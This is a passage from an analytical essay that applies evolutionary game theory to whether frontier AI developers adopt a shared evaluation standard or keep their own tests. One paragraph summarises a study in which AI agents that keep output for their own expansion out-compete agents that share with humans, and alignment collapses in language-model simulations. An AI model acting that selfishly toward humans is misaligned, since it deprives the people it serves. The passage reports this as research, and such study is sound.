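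The first corollary is that a large enough group ends up at the risk-dominant convention, even if the other convention gives everyone a higher payoff. This follows because *z*\*/*N* approaches the adoption threshold as *N* grows, and adoption is risk-dominant when that threshold is below one half.

The second corollary says that if both strategies have the same security level, meaning the same worst possible payoff, the payoff-dominant convention is also the risk-dominant one, and the group settles there. This holds in the dormitory, where a student with an incompatible computer gets nothing, whichever system it is. It would also hold for the evaluation standard if a company's own tests became worthless once its rivals had moved to the shared standard. With *c* = 0 and the other payoffs unchanged, the threshold falls from 0.6 to 3/8 and adoption wins. A payoff of zero may be realistic for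 a plug that no longer fits any socket, but a company presumably still learns something about its own model from its own tests, so *c* is unlikely to fall that far.

The words "large enough" in the first corollary matter for frontier developers. If *a* rises while the other payoffs stay at 0, 3 and 3, adoption becomes risk-dominant when *a* exceeds 6. But with ten companies, *z*\* doesn't fall below five until *a* exceeds 6.75. At *a* = 6.5, the shared standard is both payoff-dominant and risk-dominant, but reaching it takes six errors and leaving it takes only five. Sixteen companies with the same payoffs would settle on the shared standard. Group size matters because an adopter can't benefit from its own adoption, so it has one fewer adopter among its possible partners than a non-adopter does. That is one partner out of nine in a group of ten, and a much smaller share in a large group.

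### Seven errors against four

For the running example, the critical number is (10 × 3 + 2)/5 = 6.4. If all ten companies keep their own tests, seven have to adopt the shared standard by mistake before adopters earn more than the others. If all ten use the shared standard, four errors are enough to end it, because the six remaining adopters earn less than the companies with their own tests. Since it takes more errors to move the companies away from their own tests than away from the shared standard, own tests are stochastically stable, even though every company would earn 5 instead of 3 if all of them adopted. In the dormitory example, by contrast, the worse system was the one that took fewer errors to displace.

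Yildiz, in *Learning*, a set of lecture slides, derives the size of the imbalance for companies that all move to the better-paid strategy in every learning phase. The group is then always at one convention or the other when errors strike. Over a long time it must leave each convention as often as it returns, so the time it spends at each is inversely proportional to the chance of leaving. For ten companies, this gives:

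| Chance that a company errs in a period | Chance that at least seven err, ending own tests | Chance that at least four err, ending the shared standard | Periods under own tests for each period under the shared standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.00086 | 0.12 | 140 |
| 0.1 | 0.0000091 | 0.013 | 1,400 |
| 0.01 | about 1 in 860 billion | about 1 in 500,000 | 1.7 million |

The direction of this result is more robust than its size. *Population Games* (Blume, 1995) surveys the early models and works out a version in which only one player revises at a time, so the group changes convention only when enough players err before the others have corrected themselves. Suppose also that a company works out what it would earn after switching, instead of comparing what adopters and non-adopters earn now. With six adopters, a seventh gains by joining, so six errors are enough to start adoption, and it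 still takes four to end it. At an error rate of 0.1, Blume's method makes every company using its own tests 81 times as likely as every company adopting the shared standard, instead of 1,400 times.

Blume also points out that the selected convention doesn't depend on which way errors tend to go, as long as both kinds happen, but this is true only in the limit as errors become rarer. Suppose a revising company ignores payoffs with probability 0.1, and in nine of ten such cases picks the shared standard, perhaps because its staff believe in it. In the one-at-a-time version, universal adoption is then 90 times as likely as every company using its own tests. When the probability of ignoring payoffs is 0.01, every company using its own tests is nearly twice as likely as universal adoption, and at 0.001 it is 187 times as likely. Whether real companies err rarely enough for the limit result to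 apply is an empirical question.

The way benefits arrive can matter even more than this, because the number of errors needed depends only on the number of adopters at which the better-paid strategy changes. If adopters earn nothing until nine companies have joined, adoption takes nine errors to establish and two to destroy. If a regulator gives full recognition once four companies use the tests, adoption takes four errors to establish and seven to destroy, as in the dormitory, and the shared standard becomes stochastically stable. Risk dominance depends only on the four payoffs, so it can identify the wrong convention here.

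### Shocks to everyone and mistakes that people remember

Foster and Young introduced stochastic stability in *Stochastic Evolutionary Game Dynamics* (1990), shortly before the 1993 theorem. They were dissatisfied with the evolutionarily stable strategy, a standard concept in biology for behaviour that rare newcomers can't displace, because it allows for only one disturbance, after which the population has unlimited time to recover. Real disturbances keep coming and may pile up. Stochastic stability accounts for this, and they showed that its predictions can differ from those of the evolutionarily stable strategy.

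Foster and Young's shocks hit the population as a whole. Mailath describes this as one of two ways to make chance matter. In an infinitely large population, individual errors average out and never add up to an invasion, so a modeller has to disturb everyone together. Kandori and colleagues instead used a finite population, in which several individuals can happen to err at once. Imhof (2005) credits Foster and Young with what seems to be the first continuous-time replicator model with random shocks. In a replicator model, strategies grow in proportion to their relative success. For AI developers, a serious accident that pushed several companies towards common tests in the same month would be closer to Foster and Young's shocks than to a set of independent errors.

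A recent model of AI agents also shows the difference between surviving one disturbance and surviving a stream of them. In *Interactive Alignment*, Chassang (2026) considers agents that trade with one another and decide how much of their output to send to humans. Agents that send more have less left for expansion, so selfish agents tend to take over. Chassang finds that a population can resist rare selfish newcomers if its members share with humans and refuse to trade with anyone who doesn't follow the same rule. This protection fails when the population is finite and mutations continue, because strict enforcers can trade with hardly anyone once they are a minority, which makes their basin of attraction smaller than that of the selfish agents. In simulations with language models, alignment lasted longer under strict enforcement than under simple altruism, then collapsed steeply. Agents that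 share and exclude others only while they are a large enough majority did better, and with suitable settings they were stochastically stable.

Young (1993), in *The Evolution of Conventions*, reached nearly the same conclusion as Kandori and colleagues with players who know much less. In each period, a few players from a large population play the game. Each looks at a sample of others' recent plays and chooses the best reply to it, but occasionally makes a mistake. Bokrantz (2010), in *Nash equilibrium selection by convention*, specifies that a player sees *k* of the last *m* plays and defines a convention as a state in which players have played the same strict equilibrium in all *m* periods. If nobody makes mistakes and the samples are incomplete enough, a group playing a game like the stag hunt reaches a convention and stays there. When mistakes are rare, only the risk-dominant convention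 is stochastically stable, except in ties.

Suppose a company samples four of the last twelve plays. With the payoffs of the running example, it adopts the shared standard only if more than 60 per cent of its sample are adoptions, which means at least three of the four. Three mistaken adoptions can therefore start a move to the shared standard, if the right companies happen to sample them, while two mistakes the other way can start a move back. Own tests are again harder to dislodge, but the mistakes no longer have to coincide. The next learning phase can wipe out an isolated error in the model of Kandori and colleagues, whereas in Young's model the error stays in the record for *m* periods, during which companies can make a second and third. This seems closer to how companies would learn about one another's testing, since they rely on published reports and past releases and can't see what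 everyone is doing today.

The result can also fail because of how players sample past plays. Bokrantz describes a variant by Hurkens in which players may draw the same past play more than once, so one mistaken adoption could fill a company's whole sample. A single mistake may then be enough to upset either convention, so both remain stochastically stable and risk dominance doesn't determine which one survives. Young's own result covers only games with two players and two strategies each. In larger games, the stochastically stable convention need not be the risk-dominant one.

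### The assumptions to check

In his 1998 survey, Mailath suspected that evolutionary models were still too stylised for direct use in applications, and he thought applied researchers should know what they were implicitly assuming. For the conclusion that own tests outlast a shared standard, the list is fairly long:

- There are only two options. If two shared standards compete with each other and with own tests, the exact form of learning starts to matter, and the simple comparison with one half no longer works.
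- All companies have the same payoffs and deal with all the others equally often. A developer that sells mainly to governments might gain from recognition long before the rest do.
- The payoffs stay the same for as long as the group takes to reach its long-run pattern. Tests age within a few model generations, whereas seven simultaneous errors could take far longer to occur than the industry has existed.
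- Companies react to the present and neither plan ahead nor negotiate. Ten companies that could meet and agree to adopt on the same day would need no errors at all.
- They know what pays better on average. Companies that copy whoever did best in a few chance dealings can end up at a different convention.
- They care only about the average. Adoption is the gamble here, so a company that dislikes risk needs more adopters than the formula implies. *Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games* (2026) builds such attitudes into the same error-counting method. If attitudes differ, *Heterogeneous Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning in Coordination Games* (2026) shows that under some conditions the group can also rest in a polarised state, with each camp keeping its own strategy.
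- Companies err independently of one another. A scandal or a new law can move several of them at once, and then seven errors may be hardly less likely than four.
- Errors are about as likely under one convention as under the other. Bergin and Lipman (1996), in *Evolution with State-Dependent Mutations*, proved that the selection result depends on restricting how error rates vary between states. If companies left their own tests by mistake with probability ε but left the shared standard only with probability ε², the four errors that end adoption would be as rare as eight ordinary ones, and adoption would win by eight to seven.
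- Errors are rare enough. In Blume's example of 100 players and a threshold of 0.4, the two conventions were about equally likely at an error rate of 17 per cent. At 10 per cent, the group was 20,000 times as likely to be near the risk-dominant one.
- The long run comes before the limit of rare errors. Kandori and colleagues first let time go to infinity and only then let ε go to zero, which is why the starting point drops out. Over any fixed period, if errors are rare enough, the group will most likely still be at the convention where it began.

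## Choosing how companies copy one another and how they err

In the running example, the ten companies use their own tests nearly all the time if they compare payoffs averaged over the whole group and err independently at a constant rate. Changing either assumption can make the shared standard prevail instead, even if the four payoffs stay the same. A modeller therefore has to defend the revision rule and the pattern of errors as carefully as the payoffs.

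### Two adopters who happen to meet

The 1993 theorem already allows for copying, since companies can move to whichever strategy is doing better. But Kandori, Mailath and Rob calculate a strategy's success from encounters with everyone in the group, so chance pairings don't affect it. Robson and Vega-Redondo (1996), in *Efficient Equilibrium Selection in Evolutionary Games with Random Matching*, instead pair players at random and let them respond to the average payoff each strategy actually earned. As errors become rare, the group settles at the payoff-dominant equilibrium, even when the other one is risk-dominant.

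Suppose the ten companies form five random pairs in each period, and each company then copies the strategy that earned more on average. A pair could be two companies bidding for the same large contract, with a customer who compares their test results. If only one company adopts the shared standard by mistake, it earns 0 and goes back to its own tests, which earned the others 3. If two companies adopt it by mistake, they have a one in nine chance of being paired. When they are, each earns 5 and the other eight copy them, so two errors can be enough to establish the standard.

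Ending adoption takes three errors. If one company goes back to its own tests, it earns 3 while the nine adopters average 4.4. If two go back, the adopters still average at least 3.75. If three go back, there is a two-thirds chance that all three meet adopters. Four adopters then earn 5 and three earn nothing, so the adopters' average falls to 2.9, below the 3 that the other companies earn, and everyone drops the standard. Adoption is stochastically stable because it takes two errors to reach and three to leave.

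Adoption now wins by much less than own tests did before. If every company revises in every period and errs 10 per cent of the time, the two conventions are about equally common. At an error rate of 1 per cent, adoption is between six and seven times as common as own tests. When payoffs were averaged over the whole group, own tests were at least 1,400 times as common as adoption at these error rates.

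The result also needs enough players. Miękisz proves in *Equilibrium Selection in Evolutionary Games with Random Matching of Players* that the risk-dominant convention is still selected if the number of players is below (2*a* − *b* − *c*)/(*a* − *c*). This limit is 3.5 in the running example, so ten companies are enough. But if a company could gain 1.5 by staying out while the others adopt, *c* would be 4.5 and the limit would rise to 11. A single company that went back to its own tests would earn more than the adopters' average of 4.4, so one error could end adoption.

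The outcome also depends on how many companies revise their choices at once. Miękisz shows that if only one player revises at a time, a large group mostly plays the risk-dominant strategy at any given low error rate. By his formulas, even ten companies with an error rate of 1 per cent are about nine times as likely to all be using their own tests as to have all adopted the shared standard. Full adoption becomes the more likely of the two only when the error rate falls below about 0.08 per cent. When adopters happen to be paired with each other, only one company copies them before new pairs form, so this has to happen several times in a row for adoption to spread.

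Luck also matters less when companies meet often between revisions. To outdo the others, two adopters have to meet each other in more than 60 per cent of their encounters. The chance of this is 1 in 9 with one encounter per period and about 1 in 1,400 with five. As the number of encounters approaches infinity, luck disappears and the 1993 result returns. *Random matching in adaptive dynamics* (Ellison, Fudenberg and Imhof, 2009) studies when the small amount of luck that remains after many encounters still affects the long run.

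Companies that watch one another's releases fall somewhere in between. Every customer and regulator can read a published evaluation report and compare it with those of all nine rivals, which favours averaging over the whole group. But a company may compete for only a handful of large contracts between reviews of its testing policy, so luck might not average out. It can see how the public received a rival's release, but not what the rival would have earned with different tests. If two early adopters did well because they had better models, others might copy their tests by mistake. Still, it seems unlikely that eight companies would rebuild their testing after one good result for two others. Averaging over many encounters is the better default for a decision this large, although luck may matter a good deal while very few companies have tried the standard.

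### Companies that are satisfied experiment less

Changing how errors occur can also reverse the prediction. Bergin and Lipman illustrate this with a game whose payoffs are 8, 0, 4 and 6, which has the same threshold of 0.6 as the running example. Players at the better convention have little reason to experiment because they already earn the game's highest payoff, while players at the worse one may experiment in the hope of earning more.

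Suppose a company errs with probability ε when the group is in the basin of attraction of own tests, and with the smaller probability ε^α when it is in the basin of the shared standard. As errors become rare, adoption is stochastically stable if seven errors at rate ε are more likely than four at rate ε^α, which requires α to be greater than 7/4. In a large group, the threshold is 3/2. Squaring the error rate (α = 2) is enough in either case. If the rates are 0.1 and 0.01, adoption is between four and five times as common as own tests, and if they are 0.01 and 0.0001, it is 55 times as common.

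Making errors under adoption rarer by a fixed factor is not enough to make adoption stochastically stable. If they are always a tenth as likely, adoption is again more common when the rates are 0.1 and 0.01, but own tests are about 180 times as common when the rates are 0.01 and 0.001. The lower rate also has to apply throughout adoption's basin of attraction. Suppose companies revise one at a time and work out what they would earn after switching, so that adoption takes six errors to start and four to end. If only the first company to leave is unusually careful, ending adoption is as unlikely as five ordinary errors. That is still fewer than the six needed to start it, so own tests remain stochastically stable.

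Bergin and Lipman proved that a modeller can bring the group as close as desired to any long-run outcome that is possible without errors by choosing suitable small error rates for the different states. These outcomes include any division of time between the two conventions. The theorem holds for almost any way in which errors might affect behaviour. The sharp prediction therefore comes entirely from restrictions on how error rates vary across states, and a modeller who wants to keep it has to explain why companies err.

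If dissatisfaction leads companies to experiment, they will abandon the shared standard less often than their own tests, because its users earn 5 instead of 3. Experience may instead favor companies' own tests, which they have used far more than any common standard. Bergin and Lipman mention a result of Blume's in which players err less in states the group has visited often, so early conventions can become entrenched. In the online race experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han, people who had fallen behind chose the unsafe option more often, which suggests that a trailing company might be the first to leave a shared standard.

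A result by van Damme and Weibull, recounted by Newton (2008) in *Coalitional stochastic stability*, partly supports the usual assumption. They assumed that players can make mistakes less likely through effort, and put more effort into avoiding mistakes that would lose them more. Under certain conditions, error rates then remain of the same order of magnitude in every state, and the risk-dominant convention prevails again. Their model fits a company whose errors come from poor information, which it can pay to improve. It fits less well if the errors come from the strong opinions of a new head of safety.

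### When costly errors are rarer

Under a rule called logit choice, companies are less likely to make mistakes that lose them more payoff. The odds of choosing the worse strategy are e^(−*L*/η), where *L* is the payoff the company gives up by choosing it and η is the noise level. As the noise fades, how hard it is to leave a convention depends on the total payoff the erring companies give up along the way.

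Suppose again that companies revise one at a time. The first to adopt the shared standard gives up 3. The second gives up 2.4, because it already has one partner, and the sixth gives up only 0.2. Together the six give up 9.7, after which the next company gains by joining. The first company to leave full adoption gives up 2 and the fourth gives up 0.3, and together the four give up 4.7. The total for adopting is about twice the total for leaving. With equally likely errors, the comparison was six errors against four, so logit choice favors own tests even more strongly.

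In a large group, logit choice can't overturn risk dominance as long as payoffs change evenly with the number of adopters. When the loss from an error is plotted against the share of adopters, the losses from leaving each convention form a triangle. The triangle for own tests has a width of 0.6 and a height of 3, and the one for the shared standard has a width of 0.4 and a height of 2. The wider triangle is always also the taller one. This changes if benefits arrive in a jump. If an adopter earns 5 once at least four other companies use the standard, and nothing otherwise, it takes four errors to start adoption and six to end it, so adoption wins if all errors are equally likely. Under logit choice, four companies give up 3 each to start adoption and six give up 2 each to end it, so the total loss is 12 in both directions.

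*Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games*, from September 2026, combines both kinds of error with attitudes to risk. Its players value an uncertain payoff *R* at (1/β) ln E[e^(β*R*)], where E stands for the average. A positive β means that they like risk, a negative β that they dislike it, and β = 0 gives the ordinary average. In the running example, the adoption threshold becomes

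(e^(3β) − 1) / (e^(5β) − 1).

This falls below one half when β exceeds about 0.16. At that β, a company values an even chance of 5 or nothing as highly as a certain 3, although the gamble averages only 2.5. If companies like risk more than this and all errors are equally likely, a large group settles on the shared standard. Under logit choice, β must exceed about 0.25, the level at which a company values the same gamble at 3.2.

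AI companies take large risks to get ahead, so a positive β isn't absurd, but the people who decide on tests may be more cautious than those who decide on investments. The model also assumes that a player is uncertain only about whom it will meet. A company that customers compare with all nine rivals at once doesn't face that uncertainty, so its attitude to risk doesn't affect its choice unless it is unsure how many rivals will adopt the standard.

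### Settling for good enough

A company may consider other strategies only when its current one disappoints it. Binmore and Samuelson (1994), in *Muddling Through*, call such players muddlers. Every so often, a muddler compares its recent payoff, which includes some random luck, with a fixed aspiration level. If the payoff falls short, the muddler drops its strategy and copies that of a randomly chosen member of the group, with a small chance of copying wrongly. One error is enough to introduce the rival strategy, and the noise in learning can then move the whole group to the other convention. The group therefore switches conventions much sooner than it would if several companies had to err at once.

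In the running example, suppose a company hopes for a payoff of at least 2.5, and luck adds or subtracts up to 2.5, with every value equally likely. A company with its own tests earns 3 and has a 40 per cent chance of being disappointed, whatever the others do. An adopter is certain to be disappointed if it is alone and is never disappointed if nine others also adopt. If there is also a 1 per cent chance that a company drops its strategy for unrelated reasons, such as a change of management, universal adoption is 11 times as likely as every company using its own tests. If that chance is 20 per cent, every company using its own tests is 1.4 times as likely as universal adoption.

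Adoption can win here because the outcome no longer depends only on the size of the basins of attraction. Near full adoption, hardly any adopter has a reason to leave, whereas companies that use their own tests are often disappointed even when every other company does the same. In a large group, Binmore and Samuelson's criterion compares the logarithm of the chance that a company drops each strategy, averaged over all possible shares of adopters. Chances close to zero have very low logarithms, so a convention with almost no disappointed members has a great advantage. That advantage disappears if companies often change strategy for unrelated reasons.

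Binmore and Samuelson also let learning rules compete, and found that under some conditions the surviving rules select the risk-dominant equilibrium after all. So even if companies muddle today, those that survive may follow a different learning rule.

*Aspiration-based Perturbed Learning Automata in Weakly-Acyclic Games with Noisy Utility Measurements* (Chasparis, 2025) gives each player an aspiration level, which is a slowly changing average of the player's past payoffs. Each player chooses actions at random according to a set of probabilities, and raises the probability of the action it has just used in proportion to the payoff. The increase is smaller if the payoff is below the aspiration level. A two-player stag hunt ends at the risk-dominant outcome without aspirations, but adding them makes it end at the payoff-dominant outcome, even if the other outcome is risk-dominant. In long enough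 simulations with payoffs of 5, 1, 3 and 4, the players chose the payoff-dominant outcome nearly all the time.

This happens because a player who leaves either convention gets a disappointing payoff, which barely reinforces the change, so both conventions are about equally hard to leave. But when the two players' actions don't match, moving to the better outcome gives a higher payoff, so they learn it faster. With ten companies, one deviation doesn't put the group halfway between the conventions, so the two-player result doesn't automatically apply. The proof also requires every payoff to be positive, and a lone adopter in the running example gets 0. Chasparis designed the rule for distributed computing, where an engineer can decide how the players learn, which nobody can do for AI companies.

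### Seven companies that move together

In the models so far, several companies could change strategy together only by coincidence, but companies can also talk to each other and plan a joint move. Newton points out that in the standard theory, as errors become rare, a joint move that benefits everyone who takes part becomes infinitely less likely than a single harmful error. He reverses this by assuming that profitable joint moves are rare, and rarer when they need more players, but still more likely than errors.

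In the running example, six companies lose by switching to the shared standard together, but seven gain, and the remaining three then gain by joining. No group of companies gains by leaving full adoption together, because their payoffs would fall from 5 to 3, so only errors can end full adoption. Newton proves that in games with two players and two strategies, an equilibrium that is better for both players is always selected under these assumptions, and risk dominance determines the outcome only when neither equilibrium is better for both.

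Joint moves don't have to be common for this to work. For two companies that learn from samples of each other's past choices, his condition implies that joint moves need a probability of at least about ε^(2/3), where ε is the error rate. If the error rate is 1 in 1,000, that is about 1 in 100. For ten companies that respond to the whole group, a single agreement among seven replaces seven errors, so it only has to be likelier than the four simultaneous errors that would end adoption. That means a chance per period of more than 1 in 500,000 at an error rate of 1 per cent, and more than about 1 in 80 at 10 per cent.

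Newton writes that the argument is stronger in small groups that communicate well, while assuming independent errors makes more sense in large populations. Frontier developers are the first kind of group. An agreement would still need enough members. The standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly planning would start with three companies, and if only those three adopted the standard, each would earn only 1.1. They would have to bring in four more, perhaps through pledges that depend on what others do.

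Joint moves can also make things worse. Newton gives an example in which three players earn 4 each. Two of them can move together and earn 5, which leaves the third with nothing. The third then changes strategy, and all of them end up with 3. The group stays at this worse outcome because going back requires all three to agree, whereas leaving took only two. Something similar could happen if two large developers privately agreed to accept each other's results and the others responded by withdrawing from the common standard. This can't happen in the running example, which allows only one shared standard.

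If the game were a prisoner's dilemma, an agreement would not last, because every member would gain by leaving. If smaller groups move more easily than larger ones, as Newton proposes, the standard would be at a further disadvantage, because it takes many companies to set it up and only one to start its collapse.

### A rule for a few companies that plan ahead

Economists developed most of these rules for large numbers of players who react to the recent past. A frontier developer has staff who study its competitors, and it can contact those competitors directly. The 1993 model's assumption that players change course together only by accident is probably the one that fits such companies worst. It seems reasonable to let each company compare payoffs across the whole group, make errors less likely the more they reduce its payoff, and treat a joint move as a separate event with its own probability.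 The modeller then has to estimate how likely seven companies are to agree in a given year, which people in the industry could at least discuss sensibly.

The other rules are still useful as checks. If the model predicts that companies keep their own tests when they copy according to group-wide averages, but not when they copy a lucky pair, the modeller should find out whether companies have changed their tests after a rival's success or after a review of their own results. If the prediction changes when satisfied companies err less, the record of companies leaving common standards in other industries would be relevant. A prediction that holds under all the plausible rules deserves more confidence than one that needs a particular rule, and on the evidence here, the prediction that companies keep their own tests doesn't hold under all of them.

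None of these rules lets companies plan ahead, which could matter as much as copying or error. Suppose five companies have adopted the shared standard and a sixth is considering it. A myopic company refuses, because joining would bring 2.8 instead of 3. A company that expects the remaining four to follow would weigh a loss of 0.2 per period until they do against a gain of 2 per period afterwards. The first company to adopt takes a much larger risk, because it gives up 3 per period while it waits. If the others all join after five periods, it needs about eight more to recover the loss. It might accept that if it expects the standard to last, but not if the tests will be out of date by then. To include such companies, a modeller has to specify how soon each expects the others to follow, and two companies with identical payoffs may disagree about that.

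## Estimating how long a switch would take

In the running example, the model predicts that the companies will use their own tests for nearly all of the long run. They already use their own tests today, so this prediction would seem to come true over the next ten years even if the theory were wrong. A group keeps its starting convention until enough errors happen to move it, whether or not that convention is stochastically stable. The long-run result therefore applies to the next decade only if a switch between conventions would typically take a decade or less.

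Binmore and Samuelson distinguish four time horizons. In the short run, the group hardly moves from its starting point, and in the medium run it starts to respond to payoffs. In the long run it may settle at a convention, but which one depends on the starting point. In what they call the ultralong run, random shocks move the group back and forth often enough that the starting point no longer matters. The equilibrium that Kandori, Mailath and Rob call "long run" belongs to this last horizon.

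### One divided by a small probability

Suppose again that all the companies move to the strategy with the higher payoff in every period. The average waiting time for a switch is then one divided by the chance that enough companies make errors in the same period, because after too few errors the group returns to its previous strategy in the next period. For ten companies with an error rate of 10 per cent, the chances given earlier mean that adoption takes about 110,000 periods on average to arise and collapses after about 78.

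The wait grows quickly with the size of the group. These are the averages at an error rate of 10 per cent:

| Companies | Errors that start adoption | Periods until adoption arises | Errors that end adoption | Periods until it collapses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 2,200 | 2 | 12 |
| 10 | 7 | 110,000 | 4 | 78 |
| 20 | 13 | 255 million | 8 | 2,400 |

The error rate matters just as much. If ten companies err 5 per cent of the time instead of 10 per cent, they take about 12 million periods to adopt the shared standard. At 1 per cent, they take 860 billion periods, and even the easier switch from the shared standard back to their own tests takes 500,000.

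Actual waits can differ widely from these averages. Over 40 periods, or ten years if companies review their testing every quarter, ten companies with an error rate of 10 per cent have about a 1 in 2,700 chance of moving to the shared standard. If they started with the shared standard, they would have a 40 per cent chance of losing it over the same period.

A more favourable game would not necessarily help within a decade. If a regulator gave full recognition once four companies used the tests, adoption would be stochastically stable and would arise after about 78 periods at an error rate of 10 per cent. At 1 per cent, the companies would still not have switched after 500,000 periods. Lowering the error rate makes the long-run prediction more clear-cut but also lengthens the time the group takes to reach the predicted convention.

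Section 7 of the 1993 paper, including Theorem 6, covers how fast a group approaches its long-run pattern. When everyone moves to the strategy with the higher payoff in every period, the speed depends only on the chance *p* of leaving one convention in a given period and the chance *q* of leaving the other. The influence of the starting point is multiplied by 1 − *p* − *q* each period. For ten companies, this influence halves every 54 periods at an error rate of 10 per cent, and about every 350,000 periods at 1 per cent.

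Kandori, Mailath and Rob did not expect this process to displace QWERTY, the standard keyboard layout, and they thought their argument about timing suited small groups. In their dormitory example, with ten students and an error rate of 10 per cent, four errors at once bring in the better computer system after about 78 periods. A dormitory of 100 students would need 34 errors at once and would wait about 14 billion periods, and a keyboard has vastly more users. Ten frontier developers are few enough for the argument to make sense, though they need more errors to switch than ten students do.

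### What counts as a period

A period is the time between two occasions when a company reconsiders its testing policy. A frontier developer might do this at each model release, quarterly review or revision of its safety framework. The choice of occasion affects the error rate as well as the length of a period, so the length alone is not enough to convert the numbers above into years.

Suppose each company has a 10 per cent chance per quarter of adopting the shared standard by mistake. If companies review their decisions every quarter, seven mistakes coincide about once in 110,000 quarters, or 27,000 years. If they review once a year, mistakes from all four quarters are in force together, and each company has a 34 per cent chance of having made at least one. Adoption then arises after about 42 years and collapses about two years later. With weekly reviews and the same frequency of mistakes,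 the chance of a mistake is 0.8 per cent per week, and adoption takes around 70 billion years.

So companies that correct their mistakes quickly take much longer to reach the shared standard. A modeller needs to find out how long a company keeps the standard after adopting it against its own interest. Some mistakes may last, because a company that has signed a contract with an evaluator and trained its staff on the new tests probably won't drop them at the next release. Anthropic replaced its 2025 safety policy in February 2026, so a year seems a reasonable first guess for how long a mistake lasts, though policies could well change faster than the tests behind them. Even 42 years is far longer than any set of tests is likely to stay useful.

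The companies could also review one at a time, in random order, instead of all on the same day. If they do, and each works out what it would earn after switching, then at an error rate of 10 per cent full adoption takes about 4,500 reviews per company to arise, instead of 110,000, and about 56 to collapse.

Binmore and Samuelson's muddlers, who drop a strategy when it disappoints them and copy someone else, switch even faster for a given error rate. With the aspiration level and luck assumed earlier, a 1 per cent chance of dropping a strategy for unrelated reasons and a 1 per cent chance of copying wrongly, ten muddlers would move from using their own tests to all using the shared standard after about 2,900 reviews each. Companies that respond to average payoffs and err 1 per cent of the time would need 860 billion periods. The muddlers' switch would still take more than 700 years with quarterly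 reviews, which makes the theory's forecast less implausible but still not useful.

### Spreading from neighbour to neighbour

So far, we have assumed that every company deals with all the others. In *Learning, Local Interaction, and Coordination* (1993), the economist Glenn Ellison found that history largely determines what people do when a large population mixes uniformly, but evolutionary forces may decide the outcome when each person interacts with only a few neighbours.

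His main example places the players around a ring. Weidenholzer (2010) explains in *Coordination Games and Local Interactions* that a risk-dominant strategy is worth playing once half of a player's neighbours play it. A small cluster of players who adopt it by mistake therefore grows until it takes over the ring. The number of errors needed does not rise with the population, so the waiting time no longer grows very rapidly with the population.

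Suppose the ten companies are arranged in a ring, each deals only with its two neighbours, and *a* rises from 5 to 7, which lowers the adoption threshold from 0.6 to 3/7. If two neighbours adopt by mistake, each earns 7 from the other and nothing from its second neighbour. This average of 3.5 is more than the 3 they would earn without the standard, so both keep it. The companies next to them also have one adopting neighbour, so they join for the same reason. The cluster grows by two companies each period, and all ten have adopted after four periods if nobody errs again. At an error rate of 10 per cent, such a pair appears within about 11 periods on average. If each company dealt with all nine others, the same payoffs would require five errors at once and a wait of about 600 periods.

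With *a* = 5 and the threshold back at 0.6, the two neighbours average 2.5 each, less than the 3 they would get from their own tests, and both give up the shared standard. A cluster of eight eventually gives it up too, because the companies at its edges have only one adopting neighbour each and drop out, and then so do the next two. Own tests spread instead. Two neighbouring companies that leave the shared standard by mistake can end it, whereas in the fully connected group it took four. Small neighbourhoods speed up the move to the risk-dominant convention, which in the running example is the one the companies already have.

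Morris (2000), in *Contagion*, studied an infinite population in which everyone has a limited number of neighbours and always gives the best response to what those neighbours did last. The contagion threshold of a network is the highest adoption threshold at which a behaviour can spread from some finite group to everyone. Morris proved that it is at most one half on every network, so no arrangement of neighbours lets a behaviour with a higher adoption threshold spread this way.

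If the adoption threshold is above one half, a finite group of adopters must eventually stop growing, because each newcomer reduces the number of links between adopters and non-adopters. For example, a newcomer with ten neighbours and a threshold of 0.6 must have at least six neighbours who have already adopted, so its joining removes at least six of these links and adds at most four. The group starts with a finite number of such links, so it can add only a finite number of newcomers. In a population of ten, the standard could reach everyone before the links ran out, but only if the first adopters had many links to the rest, such as seven adopters who each deal with all the others.

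An adoption threshold below one half isn't always enough for the shared standard to spread, because the contagion threshold depends on the network. It is one half on a line, a quarter on a square grid where players have four neighbours, and 3/8 on the same grid with the four diagonal neighbours added. In a hierarchy where everyone has three subordinates, it is a quarter. With an adoption threshold of 3/7, the standard would spread along the line but on none of the other networks.

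According to Morris, the obstacle is cohesive groups, whose members deal mostly with one another. At a threshold of 3/7, a group can keep its own tests indefinitely if every member has more than 4/7 of its dealings inside the group. Developers that share a home market and a regulator might form such a group, in which case a standard could spread through only part of the industry.

### Fast on some networks, or on all of them

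Montanari and Saberi (2008), in *Convergence to Equilibrium in Local Interaction Games and Ising Models*, showed that having few neighbours per player is not what makes a switch fast, although Ellison's result might suggest it is. Like Ellison, they assume that the new behaviour is risk-dominant. They make an error less likely the more payoff the player loses by it, as in the logit rule. A player's payoff is summed over its neighbours, so a player loses a lot by mistakenly abandoning a behaviour that many of its neighbours share.

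The time to reach the new convention then grows exponentially with the height of a barrier, roughly the worst point the group must pass through on the easiest route. On a ring or a grid where players deal only with others nearby, the barrier stays below a fixed height however many players there are. On a random network where everyone has the same small number of neighbours, the barrier grows in proportion to the number of players, provided the new behaviour's advantage is not too large. Two networks in which everyone has four neighbours can therefore switch at vastly different speeds. The spread is slower on the random network because it lacks compact regions where the new behaviour can take hold and persist while the rest of the population still uses the old one.

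On "small-world" networks, which combine local links with some long-distance ones, the speed of the spread depends on how common the long links are. If they become rare quickly enough with distance, the barrier grows only slowly with the population, and small, tightly connected regions are the last to convert. If long links are common, the spread is as slow as on a random network.

Kreindler and Young (2012), in *Rapid Innovation Diffusion in Social Networks*, reach what looks like the opposite conclusion, that the network need not matter. In their model, the time until half the population has adopted (giving more weight to players with more neighbours) has an upper limit that holds for every network of every size, as long as the gain from the innovation exceeds 83 per cent and players initially err at least 5 per cent of the time. If the gain is at least 150 per cent, the average wait is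 under 80 reviews per player. In their example, a communication technology is twice as good as the old one, and people review their choice weekly and at first choose the best response nine times out of ten. The technology then spreads widely in less than seven months. With quarterly reviews, the same limit would be about seven and a half years, which is still within a manager's planning horizon.

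The two results are compatible because they concern different conditions. Montanari and Saberi study what happens as errors become very rare. Kreindler and Young keep the error rate fixed and fairly high, and require a large gain. At those settings, more players are expected to take up the innovation than to drop it at every level of adoption up to one half, so the switch doesn't depend on an unlikely coincidence. With a smaller gain or fewer errors, the guarantee no longer holds and the shape of the network matters again.

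Their measure of the gain, in the letters used here, is

[(*a* − *c*) − (*d* − *b*)] / (*d* − *b*).

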